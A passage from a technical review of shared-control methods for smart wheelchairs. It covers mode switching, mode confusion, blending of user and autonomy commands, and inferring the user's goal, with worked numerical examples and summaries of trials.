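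This is a clever way to measure something about the user without asking, but the experiment did not test what the desk example requires. Sonar can already distinguish a room from a hallway. The software would have to distinguish a user who wants to dock from one who wants to pass in the same room, and the simulator test did not include such a pair. Accumulating enough data for near-perfect accuracy also takes time, and the chair in the test cases has about three seconds before it must brake.

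A spasm would also disrupt the method, because the software detects a change of behaviour from joystick movement that the model failed to predict. Bell and colleagues smoothed the prediction error with a 1.5 Hz filter, which removes fast jitter but would let through a jerk lasting a second. In the slipped-hand case, the software could treat the jerk as a change of mind by the user.

The direction of the stick is cruder steering evidence, and a designer could add it to the network directly. Suppose a stick 30 degrees to the left is five times as likely from a user who doesn't want the door as from one who does. The probability of door passage in the example then drops from 0.63 to about 0.26, and the chair stays in general avoidance. The probability drops just as much if the user's hand slipped. Simpson and colleagues said a model of the user was a likely next source of information for the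 network, but that Bell's work needed to go further first. As they describe it, NavChair's automatic mode choice uses no evidence about what the user wants.

### Leaving the choice to the user

Several chairs of the same period leave the choice of mode to the user. In Wheelesley, which Holly Yanco developed in the late 1990s, the user changes mode with an extra switch or button, as in SENARIO, OMNI and MAid.

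A user who selects the mode with a switch gives the software information that NavChair's network lacks. Someone who wants the desk will not select door passage, so once it is selected, the software has a reason to distrust a sudden jerk to the left and could safely pull towards the door much more strongly than NavChair does. Of these methods, only a switch could separate the wrong-goal case from the slipped-hand case on the first reading.

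Switching modes by hand adds work for people who already find the controls difficult. If the chair doesn't return to its default mode by itself, the user has to press the switch before and after every doorway, which is 40 presses a day for someone who passes through 20 doors. Users of sip-and-puff controls may have to switch modes between driving commands on the same device. A spasm can also press the switch accidentally.

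*Development of Outdoor Navigation for a Robotic Wheelchair System*, which describes Wheelesley, proposes that a complete robotic wheelchair should switch automatically between indoor and outdoor navigation instead of leaving that choice to the user. This decision is better suited to automation than the one at the doorway, because whether the chair is indoors does not depend on what the user intends to do next.

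Software can also narrow the choice and leave the decision to the user. One later interface, for people who can operate only a single switch, highlights options on a screen one after another, and the user presses the switch when the right one lights up. The software adjusts the list to the chair's surroundings and the user's input. With four options at one second each, the last one lights up after three seconds, which is nearly all the time the chair in the test cases has before it must brake. Removing two options that make no sense in that spot cuts the longest wait to one second.

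## When the user does not know which mode is in force

Mode confusion occurs when the user is mistaken about what the chair is doing. It can happen without a wrong guess about the user's goal, and a wrong guess can happen without mode confusion. If a screen shows "door" while the user steers to the desk, the autonomy has the wrong goal, but the user is not confused because they know what the chair is about to do and object to it. Conversely, the autonomy may correctly infer that the user wants the door and still surprise them by slowing for a doorpost they haven't noticed. Better goal inference would not prevent that surprise.

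### From cockpits to wheelchairs

The term comes from aviation. Ladkin (2026), in *The States and Modes debate*, credits it to Woods and Sarter's analysis of the Airbus A320 autopilot. Bredereke and Lankenau (2004), in *Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions*, describe two cases. In 1992, the crew of an A320 near Strasbourg wanted to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, about 1,000 feet per minute, but the autopilot was in a mode where "3.3" on the display meant 3,300 feet per minute. The aircraft crashed and 87 people died. In the other case, the captain of an MD-88 set the autopilot to level off at 5,000 feet, but an adjustment to the climb rate disarmed that function without his knowledge, and the aircraft kept climbing.

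The MD-88 case is closer to a wheelchair whose software changes mode by itself. NavChair limits how often the mode may change, which reduces the number of switches but does not alert the user to them.

In *Avoiding Mode Confusion in Service Robots*, Lankenau (2001) applied the idea to rehabilitation robots, which tend to have many modes because they must suit users with different abilities. His everyday example is a cordless phone. If it rings in its cradle, lifting it answers the call, and a user who then presses the answer button out of habit hangs up.

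### The search for surprises in Rolland

Lankenau worked on Rolland, a commercial powered chair to which researchers in Bremen had added 27 sonar sensors, a laser scanner and a computer. When an obstacle lies in the chair's path, the software steers around it on the side the joystick's direction leads to. If the user steers straight at the obstacle, the software is programmed to treat this as a wish to approach it and does not change the steering.

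This avoidance routine starts automatically, and the user may not notice it. A user who kept the stick still would end up on a new heading after each detour. To prevent this, Rolland turns back to its original heading after passing the obstacle, unless the user has moved the stick.

Bredereke and Lankenau (2002), in *A Rigorous View of Mode Confusion*, took "The user must not be surprised" as their design goal and turned it into a condition that a computer can check. They treat the user's beliefs as a specification and the chair, as the user perceives it, as an implementation of that specification. The implementation has to satisfy two conditions:

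traces(perceived chair) ⊆ traces(expected chair)

failures(perceived chair) ⊆ failures(expected chair)

A trace is a sequence of events, such as "stick moves right, chair turns right". A failure is a trace together with a set of events that might not happen next. The condition on traces rules out behaviour the user thought impossible, and the condition on failures rules out the absence of an event the user thought certain. A user who knows that the chair might pass an obstacle on either side will not be surprised by the side it takes.

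On this account, a mode is a set of possible future behaviours. Two states of the chair count as different modes only if they could lead to behaviour that differs in a safety-relevant way. The chair can therefore be in a different mode from the one the user assumes for some time before anyone can tell. In one of Bredereke and Lankenau's examples, a machine and the user's mental model of it diverge at the second input but give the same outputs until the fourth.

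To apply this to Rolland, they built a model of the chair from its source code and a model of what a user believes about it from an interview with Lankenau himself, who had driven the chair extensively. They simplified both, for example by reducing all speeds to standstill, slow and fast. A program called a model checker then searched every sequence of events the two models allowed, covering about 100,000 states, and printed an example whenever the models diverged.

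In Lankenau's earlier version, the model of the chair and the model of the user's beliefs both switch from manual to automatic control when the path is not free, but each has its own signal for "free". If only the chair's signal changes, the chair goes into automatic control while the user still believes they are steering.

### An obstacle behind the user's head

The researchers found such a case while writing down what the user can perceive. When a chair turns, its rear swings out to the side and may hit something behind the user.

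Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user steers right around the end of a table. At the drive axle, the left side of the chair follows a circle with a radius of 1 m. The left rear corner is 70 cm behind the axle, so it follows a circle with a radius of √(1² + 0.7²) ≈ 1.22 m and swings out by up to 22 cm. A waste bin stands 10 cm from the chair's left side, where the user can't see it. To keep the swing within 10 cm, the software has to increase the 1 m radius to about 2.4 m.

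The user sees clear floor on the right and points the stick at it, but the chair takes a wider path. They may well push the stick further right. Moving the stick cancels the chair's usual return to its original heading, so once the chair is past the bin it follows the new stick position and turns more sharply than the user first intended. The autonomy has made no error about where the user wants to go. Bredereke's talk *A Rigorous View of Mode Confusion* lists a mistaken belief about this exception for a moved stick among the confusions that the model checker found.

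Bredereke and Lankenau proposed a light that comes on whenever the chair is avoiding an obstacle or steering back. Model checking also showed that Lankenau had wrongly believed that the steering reset to straight ahead when the chair stopped. This matters in tight spaces, where the user may need to set the steering before moving off. A third problem is that a user can give a second command before feeling the chair respond to the first.

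The remedies barely changed how the chair drove. The researchers corrected Lankenau's belief about stopping and kept the system slow enough to assume that the delay in his senses didn't matter. For the final check, they dealt with the hidden obstacle by adding to his model that he can't see behind himself. The model checker then found no further confusions. But Bredereke and Lankenau write in the same paper that teaching users about the limits of their senses has little potential, because it leaves them with several possible explanations to keep track of. The proof therefore shows that an informed user would not be surprised in principle, but it doesn't show that the user would know why the chair ran wide.

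It also holds only for one expert's beliefs, and only while they stay the same. A new user or someone with memory problems would need a different model, and the researchers acknowledge that such models are difficult and expensive to obtain. Bishop, Harrington and colleagues (2023), in *System Theoretic Process Analysis for Identification of Sources of Mode Confusion*, propose a hazard analysis to find causes across the whole system, including its users and the organisations around it.

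### A share of control that drifts

Because Bredereke and Lankenau define a mode by behaviour, their definition also covers chairs without named modes. Suppose a chair averages the two commands and gives the autonomy the weight α, but the user believes the weight is a. The difference between the command the chair carries out and the one the user expects is

(α − a)(u − q)

The first factor is the user's error about the share of control, and the second is the difference between the autonomy's command u and the user's command q. While both head for the door, the second factor is zero, so the user has no sign that α has risen until the two commands differ. If the stick points 30 degrees left and the autonomy proposes straight ahead, the chair heads 24 degrees left at α = 0.2 and 6 degrees left at α = 0.8. A user who is used to α = 0.2 may then think the joystick is faulty.

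Carlson, Leeb and colleagues, in *Online Modulation of the Level of Assistance in Shared Control Systems*, tested a controller with this kind of drift. It multiplies the strength with which obstacles repel a robot by a factor between 0 and 1. The factor rises when the user gives many commands per metre, when the software blocks many of them, or when the robot spends much of its time standing still. Eighteen people steered a simulated robot with two keys and, on parts of the course, also played a distracting computer game. The median factor was 0.687 when they only drove and 0.985 when they also played.

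The factor changes gradually. Ten times a second, the software keeps 99 percent of the old value and adds a small amount based on the user's current driving. If a user suddenly needed no help, the factor would take about 7 seconds to halve. A chair moving at 0.5 m/s would travel 3.5 m in that time, still adjusting its help for the user's earlier difficulties.

Carlson and colleagues acknowledge that people find it hard to form a mental model of a system that adapts. They told participants that the controllers differed but not how. Their questionnaire asked participants how well they thought they had driven and which controller they preferred, but not whether they had noticed the help changing, so the results can't show how much confusion those changes caused.

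### Showing the user what the chair is doing

A motorised joystick can push against the user's hand when the user's command differs from the chair's, so the user feels the disagreement without having to look anywhere. However, the force could provoke a spasm in some users, and sip-and-puff drivers have no joystick to feel. Other chairs could use lights, screens, sounds or speech.

In *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026) cite earlier work on force feedback for remotely operated robots and on head-mounted displays for wheelchairs. Each study tested feedback as part of one system, they point out, which makes it hard to tell how much the type of signal mattered. Their own experiment kept the controller fixed and varied only the feedback. Twenty-five people recruited on a university campus, with an average age of 28, used a game controller to move a robot arm. The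 software predicted which object they wanted and blended its command with theirs. Participants put groceries on shelves and sorted items for recycling, which was the more cluttered task. In some conditions they saw or heard only the software's top prediction, while in others they also received its confidence in the alternatives.

| Condition | Preferred for shelving | Preferred for sorting |
|---|---|---|
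| Box around the guessed object | 24% | 48% |
| Boxes around all candidates, with confidence | 52% | 16% |
| Spoken name of the guessed object | 12% | 16% |
| Spoken names with confidence | 0% | 8% |
| Assistance without feedback | 8% | 4% |
| No assistance | 4% | 8% |

All four kinds of feedback significantly increased the share of time in which the software's guess matched the participant's goal. They also reduced the number of times the guess changed. The four did not differ significantly on either measure, so showing the best guess was enough. Trust improved less consistently. It rose significantly only with the single box in the sorting task, where the average rating went from 4.56 to 5.52 out of 7.

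The software was the same in all these conditions, so the better guesses must have come from the participants' steering. They could see what the software had guessed and adjust their input. The same effect could help distinguish two of the test cases. A user who wants the desk and sees "door" light up would keep pushing left, while one whose hand slipped would let the stick return. Either user would have to react within the three seconds before the chair must brake.

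The experiment is limited as evidence about wheelchairs because its feedback showed the guessed goal but not the autonomy's share of control, and because participants did not have to watch where they were travelling. In *Adaptive Control in Assistive Application* (2024), people with limited arm mobility found it strenuous to keep shifting their attention between a robot arm and a display. A screen on an armrest would require similar shifts of attention from someone driving through a doorway.

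Projecting the information onto the floor avoids some of this. *SAATT Nav* (Zhang, Mehra and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of a wheelchair that projected its intended direction and a short description in front of it. Users and pedestrians reported feeling safer, more comfortable and more trusting. Zhang and colleagues object that such displays show what the chair will do but not why. In their own system, a language model writes out its reasoning and makes a new prediction every three seconds, or sooner if a pedestrian comes close. They tested it in 90 simulated runs without users, so it is unknown whether the explanations would help anyone or arrive in time. *Towards Real-World Applications with an Autonomous Powered Wheelchair* (2026) also leaves this question open. It describes a real chair that comes when hailed and follows people, but its developers ran their experiments with the seat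 empty.

### More explanation or fewer behaviours

Feedback also takes effort to use. The user has to notice a light, remember what it means and connect it with the chair's movement, and some people need a smart wheelchair because they find such things hard. One of Belsare and colleagues' participants said of the detailed speech, "It was so distracting that I couldn't concentrate on the task at all!" This person was not driving anything. The study did not include people with motor impairments or test how cognitive impairment changes the effect, but the burden is unlikely to be smaller for a user with a brain injury.

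A simpler chair needs less explaining. The path-following chair from Imperial College London has no mode changes, as Cowan and colleagues point out. Its user has to learn only one behaviour, the return to the recorded path after a detour. Adding behaviours can create new surprises. Rolland's designers removed one surprise by making the chair turn back after a detour, but created another by adding an exception for when the user had moved the stick.

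Simplicity has drawbacks, as NavChair's trouble with doorways showed, and it doesn't solve the problem of the hidden bin. Even a chair that can only stop will seem broken to a user who can't see what it has stopped for. A single light or tone on the side of the obstacle, active only while the software is changing the user's command, would address this and be easy to learn. Belsare and colleagues found that the simplest feedback worked about as well as the detailed kind, which gives this idea some support, although they studied a different machine and different users. If the user can't understand the signal, a companion walking beside the chair may still be able to move the bin.

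## Mixing two commands by a weighted average

A chair can use both commands at once by averaging them. It multiplies the user's command q by one share and the autonomy's command u by the other, and sends the sum to the motors:

û = (1 − α)q + αu

The blending weight α is the autonomy's share of the blended command. At 0 the chair drives like an ordinary powered wheelchair, and at 1 it drives itself. Some papers use α for the user's share, so the same value can have opposite meanings.

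Forward speed and turning rate are linear in the wheel speeds, so averaging two commands is the same as averaging the speed of each wheel. Suppose the user commands the left turn worked out earlier, with the right wheel at 0.57 m/s and the left at 0.43 m/s, while the autonomy commands straight travel with both at 0.50 m/s. With equal weights, the wheels run at about 0.53 and 0.47 m/s, and the chair turns half as fast as the user asked.

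*Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (Trautman, 2015) cites eight wheelchair papers that use this rule and describes it as a de facto standard for shared control outside wheelchairs too. Almost any planner can supply its command u, and most systems use the joystick reading directly as the user's command q. That leaves only the weight to choose, and Trautman notes that much of the shared-control literature consists of new ways to set it.

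The simplest weight is a constant. Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, point out that a controller that adds a joystick command to the push of a repulsive force field is blending the two with a fixed weight. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Socially-Aware Shared Control Navigation for Assistive Mobile Robots in the Built Environment*, object that a fixed weight ignores how much control each user wants. A fixed weight also ignores the surroundings, so one that keeps the chair off doorposts may feel heavy-handed in an empty hall.

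A blend also needs a rule for a centred stick. If the user lets go, q is zero, but û is still αu, so at α = 0.5 the chair carries on towards the autonomy's goal at half speed. Most people let go of a joystick to stop. *Modular and Adaptive Wheelchair Automation* (Argall) therefore offers two versions of the blend. In one, a centred stick hands control to the autonomy, and in the other, it stops the chair.

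### Between the desk and the door

In the wrong-goal case, the left doorpost is 0.45 m from the door's centre. The average of the user's heading (30 degrees left) and the autonomy's (straight ahead) depends on α as follows, if the chair holds its heading and is as wide as NavChair:

| α | Heading | Middle of the chair reaches the wall | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 27° left | 1.02 m left of the door's centre | Close to the desk |
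| 0.3 | 21° left | 0.77 m | Clips the post |
| 0.5 | 15° left | 0.54 m | Hits the post |
| 0.7 | 9° left | 0.32 m | Hits the post |
| 0.9 | 3° left | 0.10 m | Through the door |

At α = 0.5, the footplates hit the post 9 cm from their middle, although neither the user's command nor the autonomy's was aimed at it. Trautman points out that the average of two safe inputs can be unsafe, and proves that averaging is in general a suboptimal way to combine them. In this example, the post is in the chair's path for headings between about 4 and 22 degrees, which correspond to α from 0.28 to 0.87. Outside that range, the chair roughly follows one command and the other has little effect.

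In practice both parties correct their commands as the chair moves, but this helps little if each keeps aiming at its own goal. With equal weights, the chair always heads in the direction midway between the two goals, so its distances to the desk and to the door's centre shrink at the same rate. If the desk stands against the wall, those distances start at 2.31 m and 2.00 m, and the chair reaches the wall 0.42 m left of the door's centre, where it again hits the door post.

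A user who notices can steer further to compensate. To travel 30 degrees left, they have to point the stick 60 degrees left when α = 0.5 and 150 degrees left, or nearly backwards, when α = 0.8.

The table is the same in the slipped-hand case, but 0.9 is the right weight and 0.1 the wrong one. No constant α suits both people, so a chair that averages needs some evidence to decide whether to raise or lower α.

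### Weights based on confidence in the goal

Dragan and Srinivasa proposed that α should depend on how sure the autonomy is of its prediction. They worked with a robot arm that a person controls from a distance, and one of their measures of confidence is

c = max(0, 1 − d/D)

where d is the distance to the predicted goal and D is a distance beyond which confidence is zero. The designer then chooses a curve that turns c into α. Their "timid" curve raises α along with confidence but levels off below 1, so the autonomy never takes over completely. Their "aggressive" curve gives the autonomy full control soon after confidence passes a threshold.

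Eight students tried both, controlling the arm by moving their own bodies in front of a tracking camera. They always had to grasp the farther of two objects on a table. In half the tasks, the experimenters told the robot which object was the target. In the other half, the robot assumed that the user wanted whichever object was nearer to their input, so it was wrong until the input came closer to the target. The experimenters also varied the difficulty by placing the target either within easy reach or at the limit of the interface's range.

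Tasks took about 28 seconds on average. Wrong predictions added 30 seconds, and hard tasks took 23 seconds longer than easy ones. The aggressive curve was 19 seconds slower than the timid one overall, but that figure depends on the robot being wrong half the time. The timid curve was faster when the robot was wrong. When the robot was right, the aggressive curve was faster for every participant on hard tasks and about as fast as the timid curve on easy ones.

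Dragan and Srinivasa estimate from these data that the aggressive curve saves time overall if the robot is wrong in fewer than 16 percent of cases. That threshold means a wrong guess loses about five times as much time as a right guess saves. The 16 percent is a rough guide, because the sample was only eight people and the interaction of all three factors was only marginally significant.

People mostly preferred the faster curve, but some chose the timid curve on easy tasks, although it was slightly slower, because they felt more in control. Others did not realise under the aggressive curve that the robot had taken over. When the robot headed for the wrong object, users quickly moved against it, which lowered its confidence and returned control to them. The later paper *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) concluded that α should depend on the robot's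 confidence in the user as well as in itself.

Some of this does not transfer well to a wheelchair. The students' body movements showed where they wanted the arm to go, even while the arm was going somewhere else. A wheelchair user sits in the machine, so if d is the distance from the chair to the door, d shrinks as the chair approaches the door, whether the user or the autonomy is driving. With D = 4 m, confidence in the door is 0.5 at the starting point and 0.75 a metre closer. The autonomy's pull moves the chair towards the door, which raises α and strengthens the pull.

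The timid curve may also be the worse choice near a doorpost. A hand halfway between two objects on a table usually touches neither and can be moved again, but a curve that levels off at 0.6 keeps the chair heading for the post. The aggressive curve jumps past the weights that would steer the chair into the post. It may take the chair to the wrong goal, but that goal is at least an opening.

Argall uses confidence on a wheelchair for a different purpose, to decide whether the autonomy should act on a goal at all. A detected door becomes the goal only if its score passes a threshold and is clearly higher than the score of any other door. Otherwise the planner aims for the spot that the user's own smoothed command would reach in three seconds, and the two commands roughly agree. While the chair is more than a metre from the point where it would line up with the door, the score is

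c = p × 2/(1 + e^φ)

where p is how sure the software is that it has seen a door and φ is the angle between the chair's heading and that point. If φ is in radians, a chair heading straight for a clearly visible door scores 1, and one that has turned 30 degrees away still scores 0.74. The threshold would have to be above 0.74 for this chair to give up on the door once it faces the desk.

In *Learning to Arbitrate Human and Robot Control using Disagreement between Sub-Policies*, Oh, Toussaint and Mainprice (2021) trained a controller for remotely operated robots to give the person more authority at decision points, where the robot has several reasonable ways to go. A door and a desk ahead form such a point. For the chair in the test cases, this approach would mean a low α at 2 m, which helps the person who wants the desk but not the one whose hand slipped.

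### Weights based on how often the user steers

The CoNav Chair measures the user's wish for control by counting. Its software uses model predictive control, which plans a short stretch of motion, carries out the beginning and then plans again. Each cycle blends two paths and then looks for a command:

1. One planner computes a path to the destination the user picked on the map.
2. The software predicts the path the chair would follow if it obeyed the user's joystick signals.
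3. It averages the two paths point by point, giving the user's path a share η.
4. It searches for motor commands that keep the chair close to the averaged path without large inputs, and rejects any that leave free space.

Xu and colleagues set η from k, the number of control signals the user gives within a time frame. Their papers print the formula as η = 1 − e^k, which can't be right, because a single signal would give a share of about −1.7. With a minus sign in the exponent it behaves as they describe:

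η = 1 − e^(−k), so that α = e^(−k)

If the user leaves the stick alone, the chair follows its own path. One signal from the user lowers the chair's weight, α, to 0.37, two lower it to 0.14 and three to 0.05. In the wrong-goal case, one signal would aim the averaged path at the post and two would aim it near the desk, so a user who keeps signalling soon steers the chair toward their own goal.

How well this works depends on what counts as a signal. If the software counts every reading from an off-centre stick, a user gets nearly full control within a fraction of a second, even if their hand has slipped. If it counts movements of the stick, a person with a tremor gets more control than one who holds the stick steadily towards the desk. Both counts measure activity rather than skill. Xu and colleagues found significantly fewer collisions with shared control than with manual or autonomous driving,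 but their trial tested the weight and the collision-avoiding planner together.

### Weights based on how well each party is driving

Another approach, which Poncela, Urdiales and colleagues published in 2009, scores both commands at every moment and gives more weight to the better one. In *A new multi-criteria optimization strategy for shared control in wheelchair assisted navigation*, Urdiales, Peula and colleagues (2011) explain that they wanted this for hospital patients because patients never practise difficult spots if the chair switches control to the software there, and may lose abilities they still have. The switch can also feel abrupt. Under continuous blending, the user always contributes something.

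The command to the motors is

û = (1 − k)·η_R·u + k·η_H·q

Here η_R and η_H are the efficiency scores of the autonomy's command and the user's command, both between 0 and 1. Caregivers can raise or lower the user's share with the factor k, which was 0.5 by default and would be 0.75 for a patient in good physical and cognitive condition.

These weights need not add up to 1. If both commands score 0.6 and agree, the chair moves at 60 percent of the speed they ask for. Dividing by the sum of the weights gives the equivalent blending weight:

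α = (1 − k)η_R / [(1 − k)η_R + k·η_H]

Each efficiency is the plain average of three scores. Write θ for the direction of the command, θ_g for the direction of the next target and θ_o for the direction of the obstacles, all measured from the chair's current heading:

smoothness = e^(−C₁|θ|)

directness = e^(−C₂|θ_g − θ|)

safety = 1 − e^(−C₃|θ_o − θ|)

The constants C₁, C₂ and C₃ set how quickly each score changes with the angle. Smoothness is 1 for a command that keeps the present heading and falls as the turn gets sharper, because a wheelchair can't change direction abruptly. Directness is 1 for a command aimed straight at the target. A route planner supplies the target if there is one. If not, the software uses the chair's recent average heading, so people score higher for keeping to a direction.

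Safety depends on the repulsive force that obstacles exert in the autonomy's force-field method. Urdiales and colleagues call a command safest when it points the same way as this force. Their formula gives that result only if θ_o is the opposite direction, towards the obstacles, so the example below uses that direction.

This example uses the wrong-goal case with all three constants set to 1 per radian to simplify the arithmetic. The chair faces the door, which is the target, so θ_g is 0. The posts and walls on either side push equally, so their combined force points straight back and θ_o is also 0. Thirty degrees is 0.52 radians, and e^(−0.52) is 0.59.

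| Score | User, 30° left | Autonomy, straight ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothness | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| Directness | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| Safety | 0.41 | 0.00 |
| Efficiency | 0.53 | 0.67 |

With k = 0.5, the equivalent α is 0.67/(0.67 + 0.53) ≈ 0.56. The chair heads about 13 degrees left at a little under 60 percent of its speed and would reach the wall 0.47 m left of the door's centre. The post is at 0.45 m, so the chair would hit it. With k = 0.75, α drops to about 0.3 and the heading is 21 degrees. The chair would still graze the post, and would miss the desk by almost 40 cm. The chair in Rome had a separate safeguard layer against imminent collisions, so it would presumably have stopped or turned first.

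The user scores badly here for turning. Smoothness penalises any change of heading, and directness penalises heading for the desk because the software takes the door as the target. Without a planner the result would be the same at first, because the chair has been driving straight and its recent heading would become the target. The slipped-hand case gives the same scores. Efficiency measures how well a command fits a definition of good driving, so a deliberate change of destination scores as badly as a spasm.

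The example is also typical in giving an α near the middle. To reach 0.87 with k = 0.5, the autonomy has to score nearly seven times as high as the user, and Urdiales and colleagues report that they saw no extreme efficiencies in their experiments. They deliberately avoided more capable avoidance methods, including the histogram and dynamic-window methods, because a very efficient autonomy would have dominated the average and turned the chair into a self-driving one.

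### What the hospital trials compared

The 2011 paper describes a trial at Fondazione Santa Lucia, a rehabilitation hospital in Rome, in July 2007. Doctors chose 30 in-patients with a range of physical and cognitive abilities who had no experience of powered wheelchairs. Their average on the Mini-Mental State Examination, a short cognitive test, was 23.5 out of 30, just below the usual threshold for dementia, and the scores varied widely. Each patient drove along a corridor at least once in each direction, both unaided and with shared control. Each also drove through a door about 90 cm wide at least twice in each direction, but only with shared control, because the doctors considered unaided attempts unsafe.

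All 30 participants completed every task with shared control. *Shared control for wheelchairs* (Hauert, 2011) reports that the system also avoided all collisions and that performance became more similar across patients with different disabilities. *Efficiency based modulation for wheelchair driving collaborative control* (Urdiales, Fernandez-Carmona et al., 2010) likewise reports that all volunteers finished a course with a door and sharp turns, and that efficiency rose in every case.

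When each drove alone in the corridor, the autonomy averaged 92 percent efficiency and the patients 74 percent, which would give an α of about 0.56. At the door, the autonomy averaged 59 percent, partly because driving between two posts earns a poor safety score. This was its worst result, in the situation the doctors had named as the most typical difficulty for patients. The autonomy's share would have dropped there unless the patient's score fell by as much.

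The trials are good evidence that people with quite severe impairments can drive with this scheme, but weaker evidence for weighting by efficiency in particular. The main measure of success was the same score that sets the weights, so a blend with a high-scoring autonomy was likely to do well on it. The trials compared the scheme with unaided driving, not with a constant α of 0.5, which would also have pulled every patient's path towards the autonomy's and so made their performance more alike. The patients also followed set routes, so the user and the autonomy always had the same destination, and the trials could not show what happens when their destinations differ.

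Some of the same researchers later criticised basing the weights on the user's efficiency. In *Reactive adapted assistance for wheelchair navigation based on a standard skill profile*, Fdez-Carmona, Urdiales and Sandoval note that efficiency may change abruptly, which makes it an unreliable way to decide how much control the user should have.

Li, Chen and Wang's 2011 controller, which they tried with people aged 75 to 84, scores the blended command instead of the two inputs. It chooses the weights to improve that command's safety, comfort and obedience. Comfort here plays the role of smoothness, and obedience means staying close to what the user asked for. This should help in the wrong-goal case, because a heading of 15 degrees towards a post scores poorly on safety, which favours moving α away from the middle. Obedience would tend to move the heading towards the desk, including for the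 person whose hand slipped.

### Why designers still average

Averaging makes driving much easier when the autonomy has the right goal. If the autonomy proposes the centre line of the door, the average cancels part of the user's error. From 2 m away, the chair's heading can be off by 4 degrees, so the user's own heading can be off by 4/(1 − α) degrees, which is 8 degrees at α = 0.5 and 20 degrees at α = 0.8. A person whose hand wanders 15 degrees to either side would fail unaided but get through at α = 0.8.

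The method is also simple. It needs only one number beyond the chair's existing planner, and a therapist can understand what raising that number does. Its behaviour is predictable at either end of the number's range, which helps when a user wants to turn the assistance off.

When α is between 0 and 1, the weighted average is smooth, because a small change in either command or in α changes the chair's motion only slightly. Urdiales and colleagues chose it partly for this reason. It stays smooth only while the autonomy keeps the same goal. If the autonomy switches its goal from the door to the desk at α = 0.5, the chair's commanded heading jumps by 15 degrees, half the jump under full autonomous control.

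If the two commands cancel, the wheelchair stops. This happens, for example, when the user reverses at 0.2 m/s, the autonomy drives forward at 0.2 m/s and the two are weighted equally. Dragan and Srinivasa prove that the user can always escape such a standstill by giving a different command, with two exceptions. The autonomy could oppose every possible command with exactly the weight needed to cancel it, which is very unlikely, or it could hold full control and command a stop whatever the user does.

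### Checking the average for collisions

Before sending the blended command to the motors, Argall's software projects it three seconds ahead. If the resulting path hits something, the software shifts up to 0.1 of control from the user to the autonomy and projects again. It repeats this until the path is clear or the autonomy has full control, for at most ten rounds. In Argall's sample runs, the autonomy took over gradually as the chair neared an obstacle and gave control back as soon as the user turned away.

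This check prevents the chair from hitting the post. If it starts from equal shares in the wrong-goal case and looks far enough ahead to reach the wall, it tries headings of 15, 12, 9 and 6 degrees, which all hit the post, and then 3 degrees, which goes through the door. The chair avoids a collision but takes the user into the next room instead of to the desk. The check only ever shifts control towards the autonomy, which is reasonable because the planner takes obstacles into account, but this gives a wrong guess about the goal more influence. The check does much less harm if the door has already failed the confidence test, because the planner is then aiming where the user is pointing.

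A braking check, like the filters that only stop the chair, would stop the chair in front of the post without choosing the door, and the user would have to back up. The CoNav Chair's planner includes the check in its search for a command, so it won't drive into the post either, but the averaged path it tries to follow still leads there.

In the wanted-contact case, a plain average at α = 0.5 drives the chair into the half-closed door at half speed, which is roughly what the user wants. It would also drive the chair into a person standing there. With Argall's check, the autonomy's share rises until the autonomy has full control, and the chair stops short of the door.

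## Inferring the goal and planning under uncertainty about it

A single stick reading cannot distinguish the wrong-goal case from the slipped-hand case, but a series of readings can help. NavChair applied Bayes' rule to sonar and a map to choose a mode. The same rule can turn a series of joystick readings into a belief about the user's goal. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications*, a 2025 review, gives a typical example in which a chair detects several doorways and the user's first push of the stick, roughly towards one of them, makes that doorway much more likely to be the goal.

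### Updating the belief

The method needs a list of possible goals, a prior probability for each, and a user model. The user model gives the probability that someone heading for a particular goal would move the stick in the way the chair has just measured. After each reading, the software computes

b(g) ← p(reading | g) × b(g)

for every goal g and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Invented numbers can illustrate the wrong-goal case. The user usually goes through the door, so the prior is 0.8 for the door and 0.2 for the desk. The user now holds the stick 30 degrees to the left, and the software updates the goal probabilities twice a second, or once every 25 cm of travel. Each reading is three times as probable from someone who wants the desk if the user model assumes a steady hand, but only 1.2 times as probable if it assumes a tremor.

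| Time | Distance covered | Belief in the desk, steady-handed model | Belief in the desk, tremor model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 m | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 s | 0.25 m | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| 1 s | 0.5 m | 0.69 | 0.26 |
| 3 s | 1.5 m | above 0.99 | 0.43 |
| 4 s | 2 m | above 0.99 | 0.52 |

With the steady-handed model, the desk becomes the more probable goal after two readings, when the chair has moved half a metre. With the tremor model this takes eight readings, and by then the chair has covered the 2 m to the wall. The chair has to start braking after about three seconds, when the software still rates the door as more probable.

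The slow model does better if the hand slipped. A one-second spasm produces two readings, which are enough for the steady-handed model to conclude that the user wants the desk but raise the tremor model's probability for the desk only from 0.20 to 0.26. Inference therefore doesn't remove the conflict between the two cases, but it lets the designer settle it separately for each user, according to how often that person's hand slips.

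The calculation also treats every reading as independent evidence, although two readings from one spasm have a single cause. If the software kept the 3 to 1 ratio but updated ten times a second, the belief would flip in 0.2 seconds. For half a second of steering to shift the belief as much as it did at the original update rate, the ratio would have to be about 1.25 to 1 per reading.

### User models for particular people

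Demeester (2007), in *User-Adapted Plan Recognition and Shared Control for Wheelchair Driver Assistance under Uncertainty*, based a wheelchair system at KU Leuven in Belgium on a user model. He represented each possible intention as a trajectory from the chair's current position to a goal. Unlike destinations alone, trajectories can distinguish a user who wants to pull up alongside a desk from one who wants to face it. The user model gives the probability of a steering signal given the trajectory the user is trying to follow. Demeester tested the approach with a joystick and with buttons, in simulation and on a real chair.

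Hüntemann's later thesis, *Probabilistic Human-Robot Navigation*, shows why the user model has to fit the person. One of its models describes a user who cannot steer left. When most people hold the stick straight ahead, that is evidence against a goal on the left. For this user it is nearly worthless as evidence, because they would do the same if they wanted to go left. A general model would steadily lower the probability of every goal on the left, while the personal model leaves those probabilities where the user's earlier driving put them. With the personal model, the chair could take such a user to goals on the left when the user intended it.

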